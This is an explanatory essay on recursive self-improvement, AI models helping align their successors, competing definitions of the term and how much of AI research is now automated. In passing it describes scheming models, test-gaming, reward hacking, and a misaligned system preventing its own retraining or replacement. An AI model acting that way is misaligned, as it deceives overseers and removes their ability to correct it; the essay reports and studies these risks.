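# Recursive self-improvement and AI-assisted alignment research

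## How AI models are built and what alignment research adds

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same work better. AI companies already use their existing models for much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that this trend, if carried far enough, leads to a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company adds that it has not reached that point and that this outcome is not inevitable.

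The same companies also use AI for alignment research, which studies how to keep future models doing what people want. A growing part of this research is work that one model does on the models that will replace it. Whether an AI that helps make its successor safe is improving itself depends partly on what "improving" means and partly on how models are built. Safety work may not count if "improving" means "making more capable", but developers make a model safe and useful largely in the same phase of training, with the same methods.

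### Basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Finding them takes the same skill whether the user then patches or exploits them.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, even when nobody checks. For example, a misaligned coding model told to make a program pass its tests may quietly rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. The essay Keep the Future Human illustrates the harder part of alignment with an employee who follows every order perfectly but has no commitment to the organisation. Such an employee is hard to tell from a loyal one, and developers face the same difficulty with a model because behaviour is most of what they can observe.

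A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given a real codebase and bug report, and the task counts as solved if the model's change fixes the bug and passes the project's tests.

A research agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code, reads the result and decides what to do next. A research agent that works on alignment is an automated alignment researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each one reads a survey of earlier work, proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour and shares the score with the other agents.

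A successor is the next model that a developer trains with the current model's help. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the code for training Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.7 is its successor. Opus 4.7 is a separate system with its own parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), so training it does not change Opus 4.6.

### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (code, infrastructure and supervising training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next).

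Researchers first choose what to try. Capability researchers look for changes that could make a model stronger or cheaper to run, such as a new architecture (the layout of the network), different data, or another training recipe. *Introducing Flint* describes how Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI, set out to build a coding model fast enough to run on a laptop. Flint saves time by using only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Recursive's automated research system started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at once, and tried other arrangements before arriving at one with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active.

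Alignment researchers make choices of this kind too, but they choose which failure to understand or remove. Chen and colleagues chose ten, including sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, and prompt injection (obeying an instruction that someone has hidden in a document the model is processing). People are still clearly better at this step. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in judging which goals are worth pursuing.

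The next step is writing the code, most of which Claude now does at Anthropic. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This step differs little between safety and capability research, since both can use the same programs to schedule training runs or log results. Alignment researchers also write some software of their own, such as Petri, an open-source auditing tool that puts a model through simulated situations designed to draw out bad behaviour, but this takes the same programming skill. A model that gets better at programming will therefore speed up at least the engineering part of both kinds of research.

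In pretraining, the first large training run, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text. IBM's *What is LLM training?* explains that an optimisation algorithm keeps adjusting the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Arize, a software company, likens the result to a very knowledgeable autocomplete. It can continue any text, but it does not answer questions, use tools or decline a request.

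Capability researchers have much to do here because the data and architecture determine much of what the model can later become. Alignment researchers have less to do, mainly deciding which data to leave out. Chen and colleagues have so far only proposed training a forecaster that would use a planned model's training setup to predict which rare or new failures the model is likely to develop, and flag risky data before the run starts.

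Post-training turns the autocomplete into an assistant. According to NVIDIA's *What Is AI Training?*, in this phase a model can learn to follow instructions, reason, use tools, accept much longer inputs and keep to safety guidelines. Reasoning and tool use are capabilities, keeping to safety guidelines belongs to alignment, and following instructions is partly both. Developers teach all of them with the same few methods. In instruction tuning, they show the model many examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns to favor those that people or another model score higher. Preference training uses pairs of answers with the better one labeled, and it can require a lot of data. Chen and colleagues cite roughly 300,000 pairs for Tülu 3, a model with a published training recipe, and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's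 Llama 2-Chat.

Alignment research changes a model most directly in post-training, where a careless fix can do damage. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and training against one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, however well it did on safety. For larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to notice that it was in a test.

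How well AI can run post-training by itself depends on how much of the job it is given. *ANDES* (June 2026) reports that even frontier agents struggle with the whole job, in large part because searching the open web for training data, then filtering and balancing it, involves more text than they can handle in context. In August, Chen and colleagues had good results with a narrower job, in which humans had already identified the failures and supplied the benchmarks. *SIGMA* (October 2026) describes a method that needs very little from people. The developer provides a written specification of how the model should behave and a list of domains, and the model makes the training tasks, scoring guides and rewards. Because the same model makes the training material and learns from it, this is closer to literal self-improvement than a model working on its successor. In the smallest version of the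 training, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the Agentic Misalignment benchmark fell from 79.1% to 9.8%.

Developers evaluate a model during training and again at the end. They use capability benchmarks to see whether it has become stronger and safety benchmarks to see how it behaves. For instance, MASK measures deception, and HarmBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past its training.

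Benchmarks become less useful over time. Models went from the low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years, and a high score can also mislead. SWE-bench Verified is a version of the benchmark whose problems people had checked by hand. According to *How models are made*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, its own co-authors stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. A closer review had found 49 problems whose tests rejected correct fixes and 26 whose tests required behaviour not described in the problem. Frontier models could also reproduce the official solution or the problem text from the task's identification number alone, which meant that the material had been in their training data.

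Safety benchmarks share this weakness, and their results are also harder to interpret than a program's test results, because a model that behaves well in a test may have good aims or may have recognised the test. Alignment researchers try to address this by gathering more varied evidence. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents worked to raise the score on a single safety benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. They scored each failure on three to five benchmarks, kept another benchmark hidden from the agents, and then audited the trained models with Petri. They still call all these measures proxies for how a model would behave in real use.

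The last step is the decision to release. Capability results help a company judge whether the model is worth offering, and alignment research has to supply the judgement that it is safe. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give that judgement an exact form, which they call an overall safety assessment. They picture AI development as a sequence of agents, in which Agent N and human researchers together study how to align Agent N+1. At the end they must state

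P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability, given everything they have learned, that the new agent is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated: of all the agents that receive a figure of 95%, about 95% should really be free of scheming. As N grows, humans delegate more of the research to the agents, so the evidence for the estimate comes increasingly from AI.

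Companies often use new models for internal AI research before releasing them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on the automation of AI research. A model can therefore be helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company has tested it. For self-improvement, the decision to start using a model internally may matter more than its public release.

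### The four cases

The phrase "improving itself" is imprecise when an AI works on the safety of its successor, because the successor is a different system and making it safe does not necessarily make it more capable. CSET counts only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI research and development, which would exclude pure alignment work. But much alignment work also contributes to capabilities, since a model that reliably does what researchers ask is a better tool for building the next model.

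Four cases, ordered from everyday assistance to full recursive self-improvement, will serve to test the competing definitions:

- Case A: a researcher uses a coding assistant in a safety experiment.
- Case B: AI agents run an alignment project on small models, on a problem that humans chose.
- Case C: a model writes the training data that aligns a stronger successor.
- Case D: an AI designs and trains a more capable successor with no human involved.

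Cases A, B and C have happened. Case A is unsurprising at a company where a model writes four fifths of the code. Case B happened in April 2026, when Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and again when Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten failures to work on. The evidence for case C is weaker. It consists of one early experiment, also by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8 went through Anthropic's own, much more extensive alignment training, so the experiment is not evidence that a company has yet relied on this kind of work for a release.

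Nobody has reported case D. The closest example is probably Recursive's Flint model, from October 2026. Recursive says its automated research system helped develop nearly every part of the process that produced Flint, from data and training recipes to the software that runs it. But a small human team built Flint together with the agents, and the company warns users that the model may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

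At Anthropic, too, people remain involved. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of progress, including the share of AI research that AI performs. Huamani and Ortutay's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Claude was by then leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field up to 21 November 2026, describes agents that rewrite their own tools and memory, and an experiment in which a model edited its own parameters and got better at mathematics over eight rounds. It, too, lists no system that has completed the whole self-improvement loop.

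## What counts as an AI improving itself

Of the four cases, only case D, in which an AI builds a more capable successor with no human involved, fits the definitions Anthropic and the UK government now use. Some older definitions exclude even case D, because the AI builds another system and does not change itself. The loosest current usage includes case C. People disagree mostly about whether "self" means one running program, a line of models that each build the next, or a whole laboratory.

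### Better machines and self-rewriting programs

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at all of these activities, but that machine need not change itself. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, likewise describes successive generations, each creating a more intelligent one.

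Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) ends the quotation there, as many writers do. Good's full sentence, which Gizmodo has printed, adds that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So Good already expected the machine to help with its own alignment, and he treated that help as a condition for a good outcome, separate from what makes the machines better.

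Good left open how a machine would know that a new design was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, answered with a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with a program p in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment as far as the designers know it, and p itself. The axioms also include a utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

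u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. The proof searcher tries out pieces of replacement code until it can prove that

u(rewrite p now) > u(leave p as it is).

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher. A rewrite is allowed only if it is provably better than leaving p as it is, with the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite. The machine therefore doesn't automatically accept the first improvement it finds.

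The strictest definition comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that changes itself without human help, but only after proving that the change will be useful. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore cannot make some changes that would help. With limited time and memory, it also misses changes whose proofs are too long for it to find.

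Improvement here means higher expected reward, which may not mean greater capability. Schmidhuber mentions environments where repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this counts as an improvement because it raises expected reward. A change that made a system safer but no smarter could also count as self-improvement if the utility function rewarded safety.

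Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also described a running program that changes itself, but he did not require proofs. His essay of 1 December 2008 is about an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen quotes Yudkowsky's phrase for this, "rewriting your own source code in RAM". According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall or to run away, and thought steady progress at a human pace extremely unlikely.

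Yudkowsky's account depends on distinguishing the object level, which is the thinking that solves problems, from the metacognitive level, which is whatever builds or changes that thinking. In humans the levels are largely separate, because evolution built the brain and people who invent new scientific methods still use the same brain. In Yudkowsky's self-improving AI the levels merge, because the algorithm that solves problems also redesigns itself. Lermen illustrates this with a model that identifies its working memory as too small for research and enlarges it directly.

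Yudkowsky accepted the Gödel machine as an example of recursive self-improvement. He did not accept genetic engineering that raised the next generation's average IQ to 140, even though its effect on society would be enormous. Parents who did this would be in much the same position as an AI company's current model, improving their successors but not themselves.

Yampolskiy separated three things that a program might do to itself:

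- **Self-modification** changes how the code looks without making it work better. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement** makes a program work better while its basic algorithm stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, tries out many settings and keeps the best.
- **Recursive self-improvement** can replace the algorithm with an entirely different one, and do so more than once. Each version must also be better than the last at making further improvements.

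Ordinary self-improvement soon stops producing gains. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Buying extra memory does not make a system's self-improvement recursive either, because the system gets no better at improving itself, but engineering a faster kind of memory would.

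Yampolskiy also saw a difficulty with the word "self". After several replacements, little of the original code is left, so it is unclear what has improved. Yampolskiy suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This definition brings self-rewriting close to building a successor. It also assumes that the new system will have the same goals as the old one, which alignment researchers cannot take for granted.

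The same paper distinguishes direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect RSI, in which people and AI systems (or several AI systems) work together. Yampolskiy thought a limited version of the human-AI kind was already happening in 2015, as programmers used steadily better software to write better AI. But he wrote that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" because the programmers themselves did not improve.

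In a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler described AI automating more and more of the narrow technical tasks that make up AI research. In his account, this leads to "something like recursive improvement" in a base of technology, without requiring any agent to strive to become more intelligent. His long report the following year developed the idea, contrasting improvement spread across many AI services with improvement inside a single opaque agent. On this view, recursive improvement can arrive gradually, and people can go on setting the goals.

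### What the term means in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 definition of recursive self-improvement requires an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. This is close to Good's definition, except that the AI need not surpass humans at everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, applies the term to the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. If one model wrote the training code, another chose the experiments and a third judged the results, together they could meet the Institute's definition even though no single model had designed its successor. Neither definition requires an AI to understand its own workings or to change itself.

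Everyday descriptions of AI self-improvement can blur the difference between a model and its successor. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) explains RSI to news readers as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. A "version of itself" could be an edited copy or a newly trained model. Anthropic similarly imagines a future in which Claude continuously improves later versions of Claude, using one name for a whole family of models.

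Some people count AI as improving itself even when humans are involved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told *TIME* that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. A few months earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had written that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", only at AI that improves bits of the next AI (quoted by Béchard in *Scientific American*). AI had advanced in the meantime, but Hubinger and Clark were probably describing much the same situation with different definitions, since Anthropic still wrote in June that it had not reached recursive self-improvement.

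The "self" can also be larger than a family of models. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats a laboratory's AI agents as one workforce. It predicts that within a year or two there will be hundreds of thousands of these agents, and that their only objective will be to make themselves smarter. Such a workforce can improve itself even if no individual agent does.

Whether safety research counts as self-improvement depends on which of these is the self. If the self is one running system, a model that aligns its successor is not improving itself. If it is a line of models, that work changes the self, and it is self-improvement if "safer" counts as "improved". If it is a whole laboratory, even the researcher with a coding assistant in case A is a small part of the self-improvement process.

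Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the word "recursive" to safety in *ReSI*. Their automated system attacks a model to find its weaknesses, searches for a training recipe that repairs them, and then attacks the repaired model in the next round. They call this recursive only in "a bounded, operational sense", because the search procedure and the evaluation stay fixed and only the target model changes. By Yampolskiy's standard it is ordinary self-improvement at most, because the method that makes the model safer does not improve. Alignment research would be recursive in that sense only if a better-aligned model were also better at producing the next improvement.

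### Lermen's objection

Lermen thinks the newer usage is a mistake. Present AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. When they do AI research, Lermen expects them mostly to curate data, tune parameters and build better training environments, then check whether scores improved, much as human researchers do. A model may well detect that its working memory is too small and still be unable to work out how to enlarge it. Lermen would call such work automated AI research and reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that understands its own algorithm and edits it directly.

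Lermen still considers automated research dangerous, expecting it to speed up AI development substantially and humans to lose control eventually by either route unless something changes. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) covers these dangers in more detail and uses the term "automated AI research" throughout. Lermen also thinks automated research could lead to the other process if automated researchers discovered AI designs that were easier to understand.

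The objection is only partly right about the history. Good described a machine that designs other machines, so the idea of AI improvement through successors is more than forty years older than Yudkowsky's essay. Lermen's own paper traces the idea of automated AI research back to Good. But the phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not appear in Good's famous passage, and Lermen may still be right about what the phrase meant to the people who made it popular.

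Online, people sometimes call the two senses "easy" and "hard" RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and train new models. For example, GPT-5 would train GPT-6 from scratch. In hard RSI, GPT-5 would turn itself into something more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. Hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. *Recursive self-improvement*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, warned that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for it. AI companies have largely avoided the problem by training new networks instead of having old ones redesign themselves.

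The usual reply to Lermen is that a loop does not require a single AI to rewrite itself. Claude, for example, writes much of the code for Claude Code, the tool it programs with. People still direct the work, so the loop is incomplete, but each improvement to the tool helps Claude make the next one. The pace of progress depends on whether each round makes the next more productive, and a newly trained successor can do that as well as an edited original. This seems a good reason to accept the broader usage when discussing speed, but it does not answer Lermen's point about alignment.

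### Whether goals survive the change

Lermen suggests that an AI that understood how its own preferences work might be able to preserve them while rewriting itself. An AI that trains a successor would instead face the same kind of alignment problem its developers faced, and each generation could drift further from the original goals.

The Gödel machine is the best support for the hopeful part of this. It may change even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. If its reward came from curing patients, it would adopt a different goal only after proving that pursuing the new goal would cure more patients, cure them sooner, or otherwise score higher on the original function.

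This works because the designers wrote the goal as a formula and the machine can reason about its own code. Nobody has written such a formula for a language model. Whatever goals it has depend on billions of parameters that neither the model nor its developers can reason about in the same way.

Yampolskiy doubted that goals would be safe even in readable code. A proof of safety applies only to one version of the code, so a system that rewrites itself needs a new proof after each rewrite, although slightly changed code may be easier to prove safe than entirely new code. Designers could try to make the goals and the checking program unchangeable, but Yampolskiy left open whether such a system could still improve recursively. A system that became more rational might also remove the constraints its designers built in, just as a person tries to get rid of a bias.

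A model can also edit itself without understanding itself. The model in *SIGMA* became much better behaved by learning from training material it had made, without needing to understand its own parameters. With a worse specification or worse rewards, the same kind of process could presumably make a model's behaviour worse. Self-editing therefore doesn't protect a model's goals unless there is some way to check the changes.

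Some people who distinguish easy from hard RSI go further than Lermen and argue that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment. Their conclusion follows from defining hard RSI as a change that leaves the system's goals intact, so it isn't evidence about what a real system would do.

The AI's goals may also have been wrong in the first place. A misaligned AI that preserved its goals perfectly would carry the same fault into every later version, and it would have a reason to resist correction. In Lermen's 2026 paper, the worst outcome is a misaligned system capable enough to prevent its own replacement, so that developers can no longer retrain it, pause it or go back to an earlier model.

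More evidence supports the worry about successors. Zheng and colleagues write that alignment established for one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) may not carry over to the next, so developers have to re-establish it each time. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Lermen describes one way this could happen, in which a weaker model designs the training environments for a stronger one, and the stronger one learns to collect the rewards without doing the intended tasks.

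Still, an AI could train its successor from an existing model. *ReSI* starts each round with the model from the previous round, and its training recipe can mix earlier safety examples with new ones. It accepts an updated model only if the model is safer, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. It measures permitted losses against the first model, so they cannot build up unnoticed over many rounds. This is a modest practical counterpart to the Gödel machine's rule of judging a new goal by the old one, although it checks only behaviour.

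Zheng and colleagues tested four models with X-Teaming, an attack method that spans several turns of conversation and that they had left out of the training. The average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which supports the view that alignment can survive repeated updates. But every new version was a retrained form of the same model, not a much more capable successor, so the experiment does not test the harder situation that Anthropic and Lermen describe.

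A separate successor has an advantage over an AI that edits itself, because the old model still exists. Developers can compare the two and keep the old one if the new one is worse. With self-editing, they can do this only if somebody saved a copy first.

The model that builds the successor might also refuse to continue. Anthropic raises the possibility that future models will be wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve alignment. A model could have a selfish reason to stop, since a misaligned successor might threaten whatever the older model cares about. But this assumes that the older model cares about anything and that its developers would let it stop.

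Lermen is right that the newer usage groups processes with different alignment problems, but whether an AI edits itself or trains a successor does not determine whether the process is safe. In both cases, the goals are secure only if someone can check how the change affected them, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a large neural network.

### The four cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to four cases: (A) a researcher uses a coding assistant in a safety experiment, (B) agents run an alignment project on small models, (C) a model writes the data used to align its stronger successor, and (D) an AI builds a more capable successor alone.

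Three of the rows involve some judgement. Yampolskiy measures improvement in general-purpose AI mainly by intelligence, so safety work would count only if it also made AI more capable, and then only as indirect RSI. Drexler sets no threshold, so cases A to C can each be a small part of the recursive improvement of AI technology, if safety methods belong to that technology. Willison's definition includes case C because the model helps train its successor, but excludes case B because the small models in the experiment are not the agents' successors.

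| Definition | What the "self" is | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A line of machines | No | No | No | Only if the AI already surpasses humans at everything |
| Schmidhuber | One running program | No | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky | One running mind | No | No | No | No |
| Yampolskiy | Code that changes but keeps its goals | Indirect at most | Indirect at most | Indirect at most | Yes, if the successor is also better at improving AI |
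| Drexler | AI technology as a whole | A small part | A small part | A small part | Yes |
| Anthropic | A line of models | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | The whole development process | No | No | No | Yes |
| Willison | A line of models | No | No | Yes | Yes |

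## How much of the work humans still do

Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use "recursive self-improvement" only for AI development that needs no humans, so how close a laboratory is to it depends on what its staff still do. Improving an AI system takes roughly six steps: setting the goal, choosing the measure of success, proposing ideas, running experiments, judging the results and approving the new system for use. Loop closure is the share of these steps that run without a human.

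The share of work humans still do can be misleading, because some steps matter more than others. Suppose people in one laboratory only restart crashed experiments, while people in another only choose the goals and check the results. AI might do the same share of the work in both, but the second group has far more control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that anyone describing autonomous self-improvement must specify how much humans are involved and in which steps.

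### Scales of autonomy

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what the system improves.

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | An agent rewrites its own tools or memory | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model learns from data it generated | 340 |
| The evaluator | A system develops a better judge for scoring answers | 318 |
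| The research process | An agent proposes hypotheses and runs experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is loop closure, which Chen, Wang and Qu grade only by how results are checked. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, a test or another model scores the changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

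In nearly all the papers, a human supervises the loop. In one area, self-correction, researchers tried a closed loop and moved away from it. Early systems asked a language model to criticise and correct its own answers, but without outside feedback models mostly failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Newer systems check answers by running code, looking up facts or using a solver. Chen, Wang and Qu call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". They see the greatest danger in a closed loop that also changes its own evaluator, because it would rewrite its own definition of "better".

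The survey includes companies' internal work only if they publish it, so it may miss the most autonomous systems. Both of its axes also take the objective as given, so they do not record who set it.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which 35 Chinese researchers published in September 2026, grades a system by the decisions it makes about its own improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and 凤凰网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) describe its five levels:

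| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what experience it needs to learn from next |
| 4 | Turns feedback from real use into lasting changes |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process, and its successors use the new version |

The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5. Level 5 is a weaker condition than case D, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involved. At Level 5, The Rundown AI notes, people can still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases. A paper can also be placed at Level 5 without showing gains that continue from one model generation to the next. Showing such gains remains an open problem.

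Other scales define their levels differently. The team that built *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, also uses five levels, but reserves the highest for AI that identifies its own research objectives. When the main contributors rated AI's autonomy in the project, only one of their 99 ratings was a 5. The levels they assigned to individual tasks ranged from 2 to 4, so they advise against rating a whole project with a single number. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has the strictest rule, assigning Level 0 to any improvement that depends on people intervening or labelling data.

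An AI might redesign its own training method and pass the new method to its successors, but still rely on people for its goal and its data labels. Such an AI could be at Level 5 on the Chinese researchers' scale, no higher than Level 4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale, and at Level 0 on the robotics scale. A claim that a system has "reached Level 5" is therefore uninformative unless readers know which human steps the scale leaves out.

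### Code and experiments

AI has taken over writing code more completely than any other step, though at Google DeepMind people still direct most of that work. Besides the figure of more than 80% at Anthropic, 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was the main author of 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September. Only 11.9% of merge requests there (proposals to add code to the shared codebase) counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

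AI's share of the code is also a poor guide to productivity. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader of the blog added that such shares don't reflect how AI changes what a company works on. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done this work without Claude, so it did not save the company four years of labour.

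Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

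METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had in the past (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The website Globaia reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR's study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, an outside measurement of progress seems a better guide than a count of lines of code or the staff's own estimates, and METR's is much lower than either.

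METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Running experiments is the next most automated step, at least when people have fixed the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training runs because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, but the comparison with a person on the same task is fair.

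In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI published similar data on its own researchers and announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can run for eight hours on a task that a person would finish in one, or fail at it altogether.

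OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, counting only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A second report, in November, estimated how often agents succeeded with no intervention. According to The Rundown AI, that rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

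Agents are also much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A researcher could leave an agent to watch a training run overnight but still have to write much of the inference code.

### Research judgement

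The main work left to people is research judgement. For Anthropic, this includes choosing which problems to work on, telling reliable findings from doubtful ones and recognising when to give up on an approach. When an experiment fails, for example, a researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or deserves another attempt, which a test suite can't determine.

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company classified the text its agents produced by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. That share probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program. According to The Rundown AI's account of the November report, OpenAI staff said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that the company's coding agent,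 Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff also complained about the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

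These moments favour the model, because Anthropic chose them for the researcher's mistakes. The company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Neither figure is a model's overall record, which depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they go wrong in a share p of all moments, and the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat them in a share of about

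0.64p + 0.20(1 − p).

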